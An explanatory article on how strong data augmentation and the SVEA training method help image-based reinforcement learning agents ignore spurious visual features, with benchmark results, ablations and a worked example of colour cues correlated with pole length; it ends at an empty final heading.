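# Strong data augmentation and spurious features in visual reinforcement learning

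## Reinforcement learning from images and the problem of spurious features

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. In visual reinforcement learning, the agent sees only camera images, so it must learn from the reward both which parts of an image matter and how to act on them. Some details in the images, such as a shadow or the colour of an object, may predict success during training without causing it. These are called spurious features. An agent that relies on them does well only as long as they continue to predict success.

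The usual defence against spurious features is data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images while keeping the action, the reward and the learning target the same. If the agent must output the same value for a red pole and a green one, colour stops being useful to it. Mild alterations became popular in 2020. *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2021) made much stronger ones practical with a training method called SVEA.

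### Swinging up a pole

*DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) presents a widely used collection of simulated physics problems of the same name. In one of them, a cart slides along a track with a pole hanging from it on a free hinge. The agent has to swing the pole up and keep it balanced by pushing only the cart. The push is the action, a single number between −1 and 1. At every time step the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 when the pole is upright. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the return, the total reward in an episode, cannot exceed 1,000.

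*Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2019) lists the observation, which is the agent's input, as a colour picture of 84 by 84 pixels in the image version of the task. One picture shows the angle of the pole but not its speed, so agents usually take three consecutive frames stacked together. The input is then 63,504 numbers, although four numbers completely describe the physical system.

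An encoder network compresses the stack into a short list of numbers, called the representation. *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus, 2020) uses 50 numbers. Two other networks take the representation as input. The actor, or policy, chooses the action. The critic, or Q-function, written Q(s, a), estimates how much future reward action a will bring in state s. The agent stores each step (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer and trains on random batches drawn from it.

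Nobody supplies the critic with correct answers. It learns from a target that it partly makes itself, the Q-target:

y = r + γ · Q_tgt(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the actor picks there. The discount factor γ, typically 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. Q_tgt is a slowly updated copy of the critic. If r is 0.6 and Q_tgt(s′, a′) is 50, the target is 0.6 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.1, and training moves Q(s, a) towards it. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which most methods in this field build on, also adds a bonus for keeping actions varied. Since the target contains the critic's own estimate, an error in that estimate carries over into later targets.

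In Kostrikov and colleagues' set-up, the actor and critic share image-processing layers, and only the critic's error updates them. These layers therefore learn whatever features help predict future reward, whether those features cause the reward or only coincide with it.

### Overfitting to what is in view

The clearest demonstration of this problem is in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019), which trained agents on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where the reward grows as the character moves to the right. Maps of which pixels influenced the agent highlighted the clouds and the timer and scoreboard in the corner. These features track progress, because the timer runs and the background moves backwards as the character advances. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the same training reward of 5,000. When the researchers blacked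 out the scoreboard during training, the average reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. These gains are two to three times the standard deviation between runs (40), so they are probably not noise, but they hardly solve the problem.

Song and colleagues call this observational overfitting. In their simple model, the image combines two functions of the true state s: f(s), which looks the same in every level, and g_θ(s), which changes with the level θ. Within a few training levels, g_θ(s) can predict reward as well as f(s) does, but it is useless for predicting reward on a new level.

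Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent can generalize poorly for two reasons. Its representation may contain too much, as when a driving agent encodes the makes of other cars as well as their positions, then performs poorly around a make it has not seen before. Or its representation may contain too little, as when a robot encodes background landmarks as cues for when to turn but does not encode the obstacles. They distinguish the two cases by splitting the agent's shortfall from the best possible return into two parts. Recognition regret is the part that no actor could recover using this encoder's output, and decision regret is the rest, which a better actor could recover. Retraining only the actor can therefore fix the driving agent's problem, but not the robot's.

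### New colours and new pairings

What changes in the world between training and test is a separate matter, and here too one word, "generalisation", covers very different things.

An agent faces an appearance shift when it is tested with colours, backgrounds or camera positions that were absent from its training, such as a pole of a different colour. It can then lose nearly all of its performance. In *Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels*, Grigsby and Qi (2020) trained an agent to make a simulated two-legged figure walk, then tested it under 100 new combinations of floor, background, body colour, lighting and camera. The physics stayed the same, but the average return fell from 919 to 28, even though the agent had trained on images shifted by small random amounts.

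Now suppose the poles come in two lengths that need different timing, and that in training most short poles are red and most long ones blue. At test the proportions reverse. The agent has seen both colours and both lengths before, but how often they occur together has changed. This is a correlation shift, and the colour is a correlated cue, a spurious feature that varies in training along with something the task depends on. Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, describe two ways such links arise. The training data may cover too few combinations. The agent can also create links by its own behaviour, because as it gets better at reaching a goal, its position and the goal's position start to coincide in the data.

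A correlated cue causes problems because it carries real information. If a pole's colour predicts its length during training, a single number in the representation can come to encode both. When a long red pole breaks this correlation, its colour changes that number, and the actor makes mistakes even if it has already learned to handle long poles. Dunion and colleagues argue that image augmentation does not prevent this, and they added colour correlations to Control Suite tasks to test their alternative.

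That alternative is a disentangled representation, which encodes separate factors of the scene, such as colour and length, in separate numbers. Researchers usually pursue it with an auxiliary objective, an extra loss that they minimise alongside the reinforcement learning loss. Most such objectives encourage the numbers to be statistically independent, which fails when the factors themselves are correlated, so Dunion and colleagues require only that the numbers be independent given the recent past.

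### What each augmentation does to a picture

*Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (Laskin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested ten augmentations under the name RAD. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (Hansen and Wang, 2020) added random overlay. Six of these augmentations matter most for what follows.

| Augmentation | Effect on the picture | Kind |
|---|---|---|
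| Shift | Pads the edges by 4 pixels and cuts out a full-size window at random, so the scene moves by up to 4 pixels | Weak, geometric |
| Crop | Cuts a random 84-by-84 patch out of a 100-by-100 picture | Weak, geometric |
| Random convolution | Passes the picture through a filter with random weights, which changes colours and textures but leaves most outlines | Strong, photometric |
| Random overlay | Blends the picture half and half with an unrelated photograph | Strong, photometric |
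| Cutout | Covers a random patch with black or with a random colour | Erases part of the scene |
| Rotation | Turns the picture, by up to 5 degrees in some experiments and by 90, 180 or 270 in others | Geometric, strong at large angles |

Photometric augmentations change an image's colour and lighting, while geometric augmentations move its pixels. RAD applies the same augmentation to every frame in a stack so that the agent can still infer how fast objects are moving by comparing frames.

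Data augmentation relies on an assumption that Kostrikov and colleagues wrote as Q(s, a) = Q(f(s, ν), a), where f is an alteration with random settings ν. The altered image must have the same value as the original for every action. A 4-pixel shift of the cart-pole scene meets that condition well enough. A mirror image does not, because a pole falling left now appears to fall right while the stored action still pushes the cart in the original direction. Rotating the image by 180 degrees is worse, since a hanging pole then looks much like a balanced one. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, warn that rotations and flips can mislead the agent unless the actions change with them. They also note that strong augmentation needs prior knowledge, because someone has to guess which properties of the scene will vary at test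 time and randomise those.

### The test beds

The original Control Suite shows every task with the same background, camera view and lighting. It can measure how fast an agent learns, but not whether the agent copes with visual changes to the scene. Two extensions test this without changing the physics.

Hansen and Wang built the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, which trains agents in the ordinary scene and tests them zero-shot, without further training, in altered ones. Two of its four test sets randomise the colours of the background, the floor and the agent's body, one mildly and one heavily. The other two use natural video, which replaces only the sky in the easier set and the entire background, including the floor, in the harder one. On cart-pole swing-up, an agent trained with random cropping averaged 763 and 590 on the mild and heavy colour sets, then 373 and 110 on the easier and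 harder video sets. Hansen and Wang suspect that observational overfitting caused the collapse on the hardest set. They report that such agents tended to rely on features like shadows, which may correlate with reward in training and be missing at test.

*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) adds a moving camera. A setting from 0 to 1 controls the strength of each disturbance. For the camera, a higher setting widens the range of distances and the range of angles, which reaches 90 degrees at full strength. For colour, the setting determines how far each channel can differ from the original. Backgrounds come from a pool of up to 60 videos. Each disturbance can stay fixed within an episode or change from frame to frame. The "easy" benchmark sets camera and colour strength to 0.1 and uses four background videos, while "medium" sets strength to 0.2 and uses eight.

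These combined benchmarks include the disturbances in both training and testing, so the scores measure how well an agent learns with disturbances present, not zero-shot transfer. Stone and colleagues also tested agents on disturbances that appeared only after training. Even when the disturbances were present in training, the cart-pole score of SAC with random cropping fell from 843 in the clean scene to 360 on the easy setting and 272 on the medium setting, with each disturbance held fixed during an episode.

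Both suites vary colours and backgrounds independently of what the pole or the walker is doing, so they test for appearance shift. A good score on either is weak evidence of robustness to correlation shift, because neither suite has a cue that was deliberately correlated with the right behaviour before that correlation was removed.

### RAD, DrQ and the trouble with strong augmentation

The first success of augmentation in this field was in sample efficiency (how much an agent learns from a given amount of experience) and had little to do with changed scenes. Kostrikov and colleagues trained SAC from images with encoders of 220,000 to 2.4 million parameters and found that the larger ones did worse, a sign of overfitting. Randomly shifting the images by up to 4 pixels nearly eliminated the differences. Their full method, DrQ, also averages the Q-target over two shifted copies of the next state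 and the critic's error over two shifted copies of the current one. After 500,000 steps on cart-pole, it scored 868, compared with 870 for an agent that received the true physical state.

RAD is even simpler because it changes the images but not the algorithm. On the same task, it raised SAC's return from 419 to 863. The following year, *Mastering Visual Continuous Control* (2021) described this kind of augmentation as an essential component of several visual reinforcement learning algorithms.

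Stronger alterations did less well. Kostrikov and colleagues found that shifts worked better than cutout, flips, small rotations and changes of brightness. Laskin and colleagues got more mixed results. On the walking task, most augmentations beat none, and cropping was far ahead of the rest. In two video games with unseen test levels, random convolution lowered the test score after training on 100 levels, from 1.9 to 1.0 in BigFish and from 18.0 to 7.4 in StarPilot, while cropping raised both. But in a third game, where the test levels had new visual themes, random convolution helped more than cropping did. Hansen and colleagues later summed up the two papers as showing that most augmentations beyond small crops and shifts reduce sample efficiency and can make training diverge. That summary is harsher than Laskin's walking results, but it fits what Hansen and Wang found when they fed randomly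 convolved images straight into SAC. On cart-pole with the easier video backgrounds, the agent scored 176, less than half the score with cropping alone.

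## How SVEA trains on strongly altered images

Hansen and colleagues blamed such failures on how the algorithm used strongly altered images, and they kept training on them. Their method, SVEA (Stabilized Q-Value Estimation under Augmentation), changes only which images SAC uses for the critic, the Q-target and the actor. It adds no network or auxiliary objective.

### Noisy targets and over-regularisation

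RAD and DrQ alter both images in a stored transition, the current one (s) and the next one (s′), and use the altered s′ to compute the Q-target. Shifting the images by a few pixels does little harm to the target, but a strong alteration makes it depend on which random alteration was drawn.

In the cart-pole step from earlier, the reward is 0.6 and the next state s′ is worth 50, so the target is 50.1. If one random filter turns the image of s′ green, the target network might output a value of 44, and if another turns it purple, the value might be 53. The targets for the same step would then be 44.16 and 53.07, although only the colour changed. The critic is therefore trained toward a different number each time the step appears in a batch, and its errors carry over into later targets. The target network Q_tgt is updated slowly to keep targets steady, but altering s′ makes them unsteady again.

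Hansen and colleagues call the other fault over-regularisation. Regularisation is any constraint that stops a network from fitting accidental details of its training data, and augmentation is a mild form of it in ordinary image classification. In reinforcement learning, the agent struggles to learn even the unaltered task. If the critic trains only on strongly altered pictures, its large errors on them dominate its updates, and its estimates get worse for altered and unaltered pictures alike. Since Q_tgt slowly copies the critic, the bad estimates reach the targets too, even if s′ is unaltered.

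To see how far apart the estimates can be, they compared the critic's values for the same observations before and after an alteration, using DrQ agents that had finished training with small shifts. Strong augmentations produced large differences. Ma and colleagues reprint this result in their survey and also show that such an agent chooses different actions for the altered images. These agents had never trained on strong alterations, so the measurement shows how noisy the targets would be at the start of training on them, but not how much of that noise would remain after training.

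### One batch through the update

SVEA lets strongly altered images into one place only, the critic's prediction for the current state. Its loss has two terms, which share a single target:

L = α · (Q(s, a) − y)² + β · (Q(s_aug, a) − y)²

Here s_aug is the altered copy of s, and y is the usual Q-target, computed from the unaltered s′. The weights α and β are both 0.5 in all the experiments with convolutional encoders, the standard kind of image network. One update runs as follows, with invented values for a single step in the batch.

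1. The algorithm draws 128 steps from the replay buffer. In ours, the reward is 0.6.
2. It updates the actor on the unaltered s.
3. The actor picks a′ from the unaltered s′. Q_tgt values that choice at 50, so y is again 50.1 (leaving out SAC's bonus for varied actions).
4. The algorithm recolours s to make s_aug and leaves the action and the target alone. It stacks the 128 originals and the 128 altered copies into one batch of 256, in which every target appears twice.
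5. The critic predicts 49.1 from the original picture and 44.1 from the recoloured one. The errors are 1 and 6, and the loss is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 36 = 18.5.
6. A gradient step moves both predictions towards 50.1. At every second update, Q_tgt moves a small part of the way towards the new critic.

The loss teaches the critic to disregard colour because it implicitly penalises disagreement between the predictions for the two pictures. With equal weights of 0.5, the loss equals the squared error of the average prediction plus the square of half the difference between the two predictions. In the example, the average is 46.6, which is 3.5 short of the target, and half the difference is 2.5, so the loss is 12.25 + 6.25 = 18.5. Without the original stream, the critic would get no such direct comparison within a step.

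SVEA still shifts every image by up to 4 pixels, as DrQ does, including the "unaltered" images used to compute the targets. The targets therefore keep the small amount of noise already present in earlier methods. SVEA also assumes that the strong alteration is optimality-invariant, meaning that it leaves the value of every action unchanged.

### How the actor is meant to benefit

The actor never trains on recoloured images. Hansen and colleagues expect it to generalise anyway because it shares an encoder with the critic. If the critic's loss makes the encoder discard colour, the actor receives features without colour information.

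That inheritance is plausible, but the loss does not guarantee it. The shared encoder has 11 convolutional layers and outputs 14,112 numbers. The actor and the critic each compress these with a layer of their own, followed by three more layers. The loss only pushes the critic's final value to be the same for both pictures. The critic could achieve this by cancelling a colour signal in its own layers, while the encoder still passed that signal to the actor. An actor that had only seen one set of colours might then respond unpredictably to a new one. SVEA's good scores in recoloured scenes suggest that a large part of the invariance is in the encoder. *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) nevertheless treats this indirect route as a limitation and alters the actor's input as well.

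Keeping the actor on ordinary images helps during training because the actor receives images of the task as it looks in the simulator, and distorted images don't affect the choice of a′ in the target.

### Training under six augmentations

Hansen and colleagues first tested whether the change stabilises training. They ran SVEA and DrQ on five Control Suite tasks under six augmentations: random convolution, random overlay, cutout, rotation, blur and affine-jitter (a random distortion of the picture). Both methods used SAC and also applied the same small image shifts. They ran each combination five times.

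SVEA had better sample efficiency than DrQ in 27 of the 30 combinations, the same 27 in which the added augmentation impaired DrQ. The size of the impairment varied greatly between tasks. Most augmentations hardly affected DrQ when a two-legged figure had only to stand, but all six made it markedly unstable on cart-pole swing-up. In each case, SVEA learned about as fast as DrQ did without strong augmentation, so it prevented the impairment during training but did not speed up learning in the original scene.

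DrQ's own remedy for noisy targets is its averaging over altered copies. With K copies of the next state, in the notation that Ma and colleagues use, its target is:

y = r + γ · (1/K) · Σ Q(f(s′, ν′_k), a′_k)

Averaging the target over K independently augmented copies reduces its random spread only by a factor of √K, so halving the spread takes four copies, each of which must pass through the networks. SVEA avoids most of this noise, so it doesn't need to average over copies. Hansen and colleagues found that DrQ needed about six times as much wall-clock time to match SVEA's sample efficiency.

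SVEA also helps when built on RAD, which uses random crops where DrQ uses shifts. RAD was even more fragile than DrQ when random convolution was added, and SVEA brought its performance back to roughly the level SVEA reached on DrQ.

Stable training was a poor predictor of generalisation. SVEA trained about equally well under all six augmentations, but its scores in recoloured scenes differed widely. Random convolution, overlay and affine-jitter gave the best scores there, and these three had also destabilised DrQ the most.

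### Removing the parts one at a time

An ablation removes or changes one part of a method to find out what it contributes. The results below are from the walking task, with random convolution as the strong augmentation and randomly recoloured scenes as the test. Each entry gives the mean return and standard deviation over five runs.

| Variant | Return in training scene | Return in recoloured scenes |
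|---|---|---|
| DrQ, shifts only | 892 ± 65 | 520 ± 91 |
| DrQ, strong alteration throughout | 560 ± 158 | 569 ± 139 |
| Altered stream only, unaltered target | 596 ± 55 | 569 ± 139 |
| Both streams in critic, target and actor | 927 ± 24 | 599 ± 214 |
| Both streams in critic, altered target | 872 ± 53 | 605 ± 148 |
| SVEA | 833 ± 91 | 760 ± 145 |

The table supports the over-regularisation diagnosis better than the noisy-target one. When DrQ trains with strong alteration throughout, switching to a clean target raises the training return only from 560 to 596. Restoring the unaltered stream as well raises it to 833. With both streams in the critic and an altered target, the training return is 872, slightly higher than SVEA's. On this task, at least, noise in the target cannot be the main reason that DrQ's return fell so far.

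What the clean target seems to improve is the test score, which is 760 with it and 605 without. The evidence for that gap is thin. With five runs on each side and standard deviations near 150, the difference is about 1.7 times its own standard error, and the comparison covers a single task. The variant that mixes both streams everywhere has the best training return of all, 927, and one of the widest spreads in the test. Hansen and colleagues judge the variants by their test scores, and by that measure SVEA is clearly ahead of its rivals on average. Anyone who cared only about the training scene would have no reason to prefer it. (Two rows also share the same test result down to the standard deviation, 569 ± 139, which may be a copying slip.)

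*VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence that an agent should keep some ordinary images, this time from a different family of algorithms. It trained an agent that learns a model of its environment and plans with it, applying small shifts to half of each batch and shifts plus random overlay to the other half. On two Control Suite tasks, the return in visually changed scenes averaged 823, compared with 516 when the whole batch was overlaid. Uneven mixtures also did worse than the half-and-half split, both on these tasks and on simulated robot manipulation. On manipulation, however, overlaying every image beat using shifts alone (189 against 113), so the harm from over-regularisation has to be weighed against how large a visual change the agent will meet.

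### Each augmentation prepares the agent for different changes

For the main test of generalisation, Hansen and colleagues trained agents in the ordinary scene and tested them, without further training, on three sets from the DMControl Generalization Benchmark: heavy random colours, easier video backgrounds and harder video backgrounds. SVEA had the highest mean score in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and test set. SODA, an earlier method that uses altered images in an auxiliary objective, had the highest mean in the other three, leading SVEA by no more than 4 points in two of them.

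SVEA's scores depend on the augmentation behind them:

| Task | Random colours, conv | Random colours, overlay | Easier videos, overlay | Harder videos, overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 760 | 749 | 819 | 377 |
| Walker, stand | 942 | 933 | 961 | 834 |
| Cart-pole, swing up | 837 | 832 | 782 | 393 |
| Ball in cup, catch | 961 | 959 | 871 | 403 |
| Finger, spin | 977 | 972 | 808 | 335 |

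In recoloured scenes, the choice between the two augmentations made little difference. Random convolution scored higher on every task, but by at most 11 points, far less than the spread between runs on the walking task. The choice made a larger difference with video backgrounds. On the walking task with the easier videos, the agent trained with overlay scored 819 and the one trained with random convolution scored 612. Both agents used the same algorithm and had the same amount of experience, so the 207-point difference comes from the choice of augmentation.

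The difference probably comes from how the two augmentations change the image. Random convolution changes colours but adds no new objects, and a plain sky stays fairly plain, so the agent practises ignoring colour but never has to ignore a tree or a moving car. Random overlay blends in photographs, which add unfamiliar edges and shapes and also shift the scene's colours, so it prepares the agent for both kinds of test.

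SVEA trained with overlay scores lower on the harder videos, which replace the floor as well as the sky. Its score drops from 819 to 377 on walking and from 808 to 335 on finger spinning, in which a simulated finger flicks a hinged body round. Standing loses much less. SVEA is still far ahead of DrQ, which scored between 71 and 289 on the five tasks. Overlay's half-transparent photographs leave the floor and shadows faintly visible, so an agent could still make some use of the ground throughout training, whereas the harder videos remove the floor and shadows altogether.

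One response is to train on more than one alteration. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, pick random convolution or random overlay with equal probability for each batch, because they found that methods trained with a single augmentation inherit its bias. They report that other algorithms also gain from the mixture, though less than their own, and suggest that the two alterations may partly interfere. Someone still has to guess which changes the mixture should cover. As Ma and colleagues note, the guess is easy for this benchmark, because it changes only the scene's appearance, which is what these augmentations randomise.

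Hansen and colleagues also used the Distracting Control Suite, but trained without its disturbances. They slowed the disturbances to one change every two simulation steps, because tasks in which the agent repeats each action for many steps would otherwise have been disproportionately hard. At low intensity, SVEA generalised 42% better than the baseline. As the intensity rose, it stayed ahead of DrQ on every task except ball-and-cup at the highest setting. The lead at low intensity is substantial, but the score combines three kinds of disturbance and does not separate robustness to camera changes from robustness to colour changes.

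Both suites test appearance shift, and SVEA's training did not include a visual cue correlated with the correct behaviour. The agents trained in a single scene with fixed colours, so body colour could not vary with the correct behaviour. The results are good evidence that SVEA stabilises training and helps an agent cope with an unfamiliar appearance, but they do not show whether it also helps with a correlated cue.

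### A larger encoder and a robot arm

DrQ's gap between training and test scores becomes extreme when its encoder is a vision transformer, a network that cuts the picture into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. Hansen and colleagues used one with 489,600 parameters that divides a 96-by-96-pixel picture into 144 patches. On the walking task with this encoder, DrQ and SVEA scored almost the same in the training scene (920 and 918), but in recoloured scenes DrQ scored 94 and SVEA scored 877.

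DrQ's test score with the transformer is less than a fifth of its score with the convolutional encoder, so the transformer overfits to the training scene far more when nothing discourages it. Strong augmentation without SVEA's changes did not solve the problem. DrQ with random convolution scored 286 in the training scene and 470 in the recoloured ones. The lower score in the scene where the agent gathered all its experience is consistent with over-regularisation, although the training scores varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 225).

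SVEA also scored higher with the transformer than with the convolutional encoder, which had scored 760. This comparison is less controlled, because the transformer agents received larger images and trained on batches of 512 instead of 128, with different loss weights. They used fewer frames (300,000 instead of 500,000) but took about six days to train on one graphics processor, compared with one day for the convolutional agents.

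The last set of experiments used a simulated robot arm. In the hardest of the three tasks, the arm had 50 time steps to push a cube to a red mark, and a run succeeded if the cube was on the mark for at least a quarter of those steps. The test randomised the camera position, colours, lighting and background together.

| Method | Push, success in training scene | Push, success in test scenes |
|---|---|---|
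| DrQ | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| SVEA | 0.72 | 0.48 |

SVEA succeeds slightly less often than DrQ in the training scene, but it keeps two thirds of its success rate in the test, while DrQ keeps about one third. SVEA still fails more than half the time in the test. Because the test changes everything at once, the failures could come from colours that random convolution covered poorly or from camera positions that it did not cover at all, since recolouring an image does not change the viewpoint.

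### Results since 2021

SVEA's results date from 2021, and other methods have since scored higher. In their December 2022 survey, Ma and colleagues listed four methods that beat SVEA's 760 for walking in random colours, with a top score of 884, although SVEA still had the best result for finger spinning in random colours. The July 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues covers the same 15 combinations of task and test set, and their method leads in nine of them. It scores slightly higher than SVEA in recoloured scenes, for example 857 against 832 on cart-pole, and much higher with the harder videos, at 725 against 393 on cart-pole and 833 against 335 on finger spinning.

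SVEA has become a standard baseline. In October 2026, Park and colleagues compared nine methods under seven kinds of visual change, with ten runs each. SVEA came third on both Control Suite and robot manipulation tasks. It averaged 726 on the Control Suite and 83 on robot manipulation, while their own method averaged 778 and 132.

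## Formal arguments about which cues augmentation can remove

SVEA's agents trained in scenes whose colours carried no information about the right action. Arithmetic partly determines whether the same training would also remove a cue that is correlated with the right action, and a small example shows the difficulty.

### Alterations that leave values unchanged

Augmentation relies on what Kostrikov and colleagues call optimality-invariant transformations, which leave the value of every action unchanged:

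Q(s, a) = Q(t(s), a)

The task determines whether this equation holds, before any training starts. It holds for repainting a pole, because repainting does not change how the pole swings. The equation is also a goal for training. Hu, Jiang and Weng (2024), in *Revisiting Data Augmentation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call a critic that satisfies it Q-invariant. They separately define a policy as invariant if it chooses actions with the same probabilities for s and t(s).

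Invariance helps at test time only if the random changes in training cover the change the agent meets. Hansen and colleagues also describe the test change as a transformation with unknown settings, and expect better generalisation when the training range is wide enough to overlap with it. For example, a critic that has learned to ignore every hue between red and orange may still respond unpredictably to a blue pole. Batra and Sukhatme (2024), in *Zero-Shot Generalization of Vision-Based RL Without Data Augmentation*, object that an agent trained with random convolution may score well in recoloured scenes only because the training images already resembled the test images.

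Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, prove bounds on how much return an agent can lose when distractors appear only at test time. The most important term in these bounds is the distance between the encoder's representations of an image with and without the distractor. The theory addresses appearance shift and covers algorithms that learn only from the current policy's data, so it does not apply to SAC.

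A correlated cue needs a different kind of coverage. The agent has already seen both colours, so what has to vary is the pairing of colour with length. Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, express this in causal terms. In their model, a picture is a function f of two groups of features: h_y, which belongs to the thing to be predicted, and h_d, which comes from the circumstances of data collection. A hidden common cause links the groups, as when a country has both more cows and more green pasture. Moving a cow into a desert would break the link. Altering the picture has the same effect if

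aug(f(h_d, h_y)) = f(do(h_d), h_y)

where do(h_d) means setting h_d at random, whatever h_y happens to be. In other words, the altered picture must look like one that the world would have produced if only the cue had been different.

### An invented example with two poles

Suppose a cart has to swing up either a short pole or a long one. The two are equally common and need different behaviours. The right behaviour earns a return of 900 and the wrong one 300. In 90% of training episodes, short poles are red and long poles are blue. In the other 10%, the colours are swapped.

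A policy that relies on colour picks the right behaviour in 90% of training episodes and averages 0.9 × 900 + 0.1 × 300 = 840, while one that relies on length always picks the right behaviour.

| Episodes in which colour matches length | Policy that goes by colour | Policy that goes by length |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (training) | 840 | 900 |
| 50% (no correlation) | 600 | 900 |
| 10% (link reversed) | 360 | 900 |

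An agent that uses length instead of colour therefore scores only 60 points more in training, but 540 more once the link reverses. Variation between training runs could easily hide a 60-point gap, so a training curve might not show which policy an agent had learned.

### Why an easy cue persists beside a perfect one

With unlimited data and a perfect optimiser, the agent would still collect those 60 points, because length is visible and always reliable. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) treats this combination of a fully informative core feature and an imperfect spurious one as a standard case in research on spurious correlations. The core feature has an advantage only in episodes where the two features disagree, which here are one in ten.

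A critic can remove most of its error by using colour alone. The short-pole behaviour has a value of 900 for a short pole and 300 for a long one. A critic that cannot distinguish the poles predicts 600 every time, with a mean squared error of 90,000. If it uses colour, its best predictions are 840 for red and 360 for blue, which reduces the error by 64%, to 32,400. Nine tenths of the remaining error comes from the rare mismatched episodes. If colour is easier to extract from the pixels than pole length, most of the training signal for learning about poles may be gone before the critic can measure one.

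Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues studied this competition in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023). They distinguished a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the answer) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). In their synthetic data, the core feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. When the other feature, the shortcut, was only 85% predictive but 64 times as strong, networks relied on it more than a statistically optimal classifier would, and deeper networks did so more than shallow ones. In pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the answer, an image classifier favoured the larger shape even when the smaller one was more predictive.

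These were classifiers, and their core feature was never perfect, so the comparison with a pole-swinging agent is an analogy. It is a close one because any patch of the pole reveals its colour, while measuring its length requires finding both ends. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) adds that a shortcut becomes more available as its correlation with the true label rises. Raising the match in the example from 90% to 99% would then both make colour easier to learn and cut the reward for dropping it from 60 points to 6.

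### Shifting, overlaying and recolouring the poles

A shift of up to 4 pixels does not remove the cue, because the red pole is still red and colour still matches length in 90% of the altered pictures. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) measured something similar on rendered 3D objects. They trained an encoder to give two altered copies of a picture similar representations, then checked how well the representation predicted each property of the scene, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score for the object's hue was 0.87 with large crops and 0.10 with colour distortion.

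Random overlay makes the colour cue weaker. If a red pole has brightness 200 in the red channel and a blue pole has 40, blending the image equally with a photograph halves the gap from 160 to 80 and adds a random amount to each value. The photograph is unrelated to the pole's length, so it makes the colour harder to read without changing how the colour predicts length.

Full independent recolouring is the intervention do(h_d) with colour as the cue. It gives the pole a new colour chosen without regard to its length. If the new colour is red or blue with equal probability, it matches the length in 50% of the altered pictures, so using colour only increases the critic's error on them.

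Random convolution comes close to full recolouring, but it applies one filter to the whole picture, so some relations between colours survive. Judging from how the filter works, if the blue pole is exactly the colour of the sky, it will match the sky under every filter, and the agent can use that match as a cue instead of the colour blue. Recolouring the pole alone would avoid the problem but would require locating the pole in every frame.

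An image-classification test supports the general pattern. In *Network Randomization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained a network on bright dogs and dark cats, then tested it on dark dogs and bright cats. Without augmentation it was right 40.3% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Cutout, which doesn't change the brightness of the fur it leaves visible, reached 41.2%, and moderate colour jitter reached 43.5%. Their random-convolution method reached 84.4%. Converting the pictures to greyscale fits the pattern less well, because it reached 70.9% even though it preserves brightness. The network had presumably relied on hue as well.

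### How a SVEA-type loss can keep the cue

The following argument is derived from the loss and has no experimental support. Suppose that the strong alteration is perfect recolouring, so that colour matches length in 50% of altered pictures, compared with 90% of unaltered ones. SVEA computes half of the critic's loss on unaltered pictures, so colour still matches length in 70% of the pictures overall. Hu and colleagues prove more generally that adding a loss term to pull the altered picture's value towards the ordinary target is equivalent to plain augmentation that leaves the picture unchanged more often.

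How much colour the critic then keeps depends on how well it can read length. Let its prediction for the short-pole behaviour be

600 + 300 · (l·L + c·C)

where L is +1 for a short pole and −1 for a long one, and C is +1 for red and −1 for blue. The correct weights are l = 1 and c = 0. For a given l, the colour weight that minimises the average squared error is:

- c = 0.8 · (1 − l) with unaltered images only
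- c = 0.4 · (1 − l) with SVEA's half-and-half mixture
- c = 0 with recoloured images only

If the critic has only half learned to use length (l = 0.5), its best colour weight is 0.4 without augmentation and 0.2 with SVEA. The mixture halves the colour weight, which reaches zero only when the critic has fully learned to use length.

*Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks (2025)* proves that a linear network trained on every transformation in a group, all equally weighted, has the same best solution as a network with the invariance built in. Hue rotations through the full colour circle form such a group. SVEA gives half of the total weight to unaugmented images, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

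A deep critic could also keep the cue by using colour on ordinary pictures and ignoring it on strongly altered ones, since the two usually look different. With l = 0.5, this gives a lower loss than any single colour weight, even though the critic's two predictions for the same step then disagree.

The actor trains only on unaltered images, where relying on colour already earns 840 of the possible 900. Hansen and colleagues block the actor's gradient from reaching the encoder, so the actor can neither restore colour information that the critic's loss has removed nor remove any that remains. Training the actor on altered images as well is only a partial remedy. Hu and colleagues show that this makes the policy invariant provided the critic already is, and they recommend directly penalising differences between the policy's outputs.

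### When colour matters to the task

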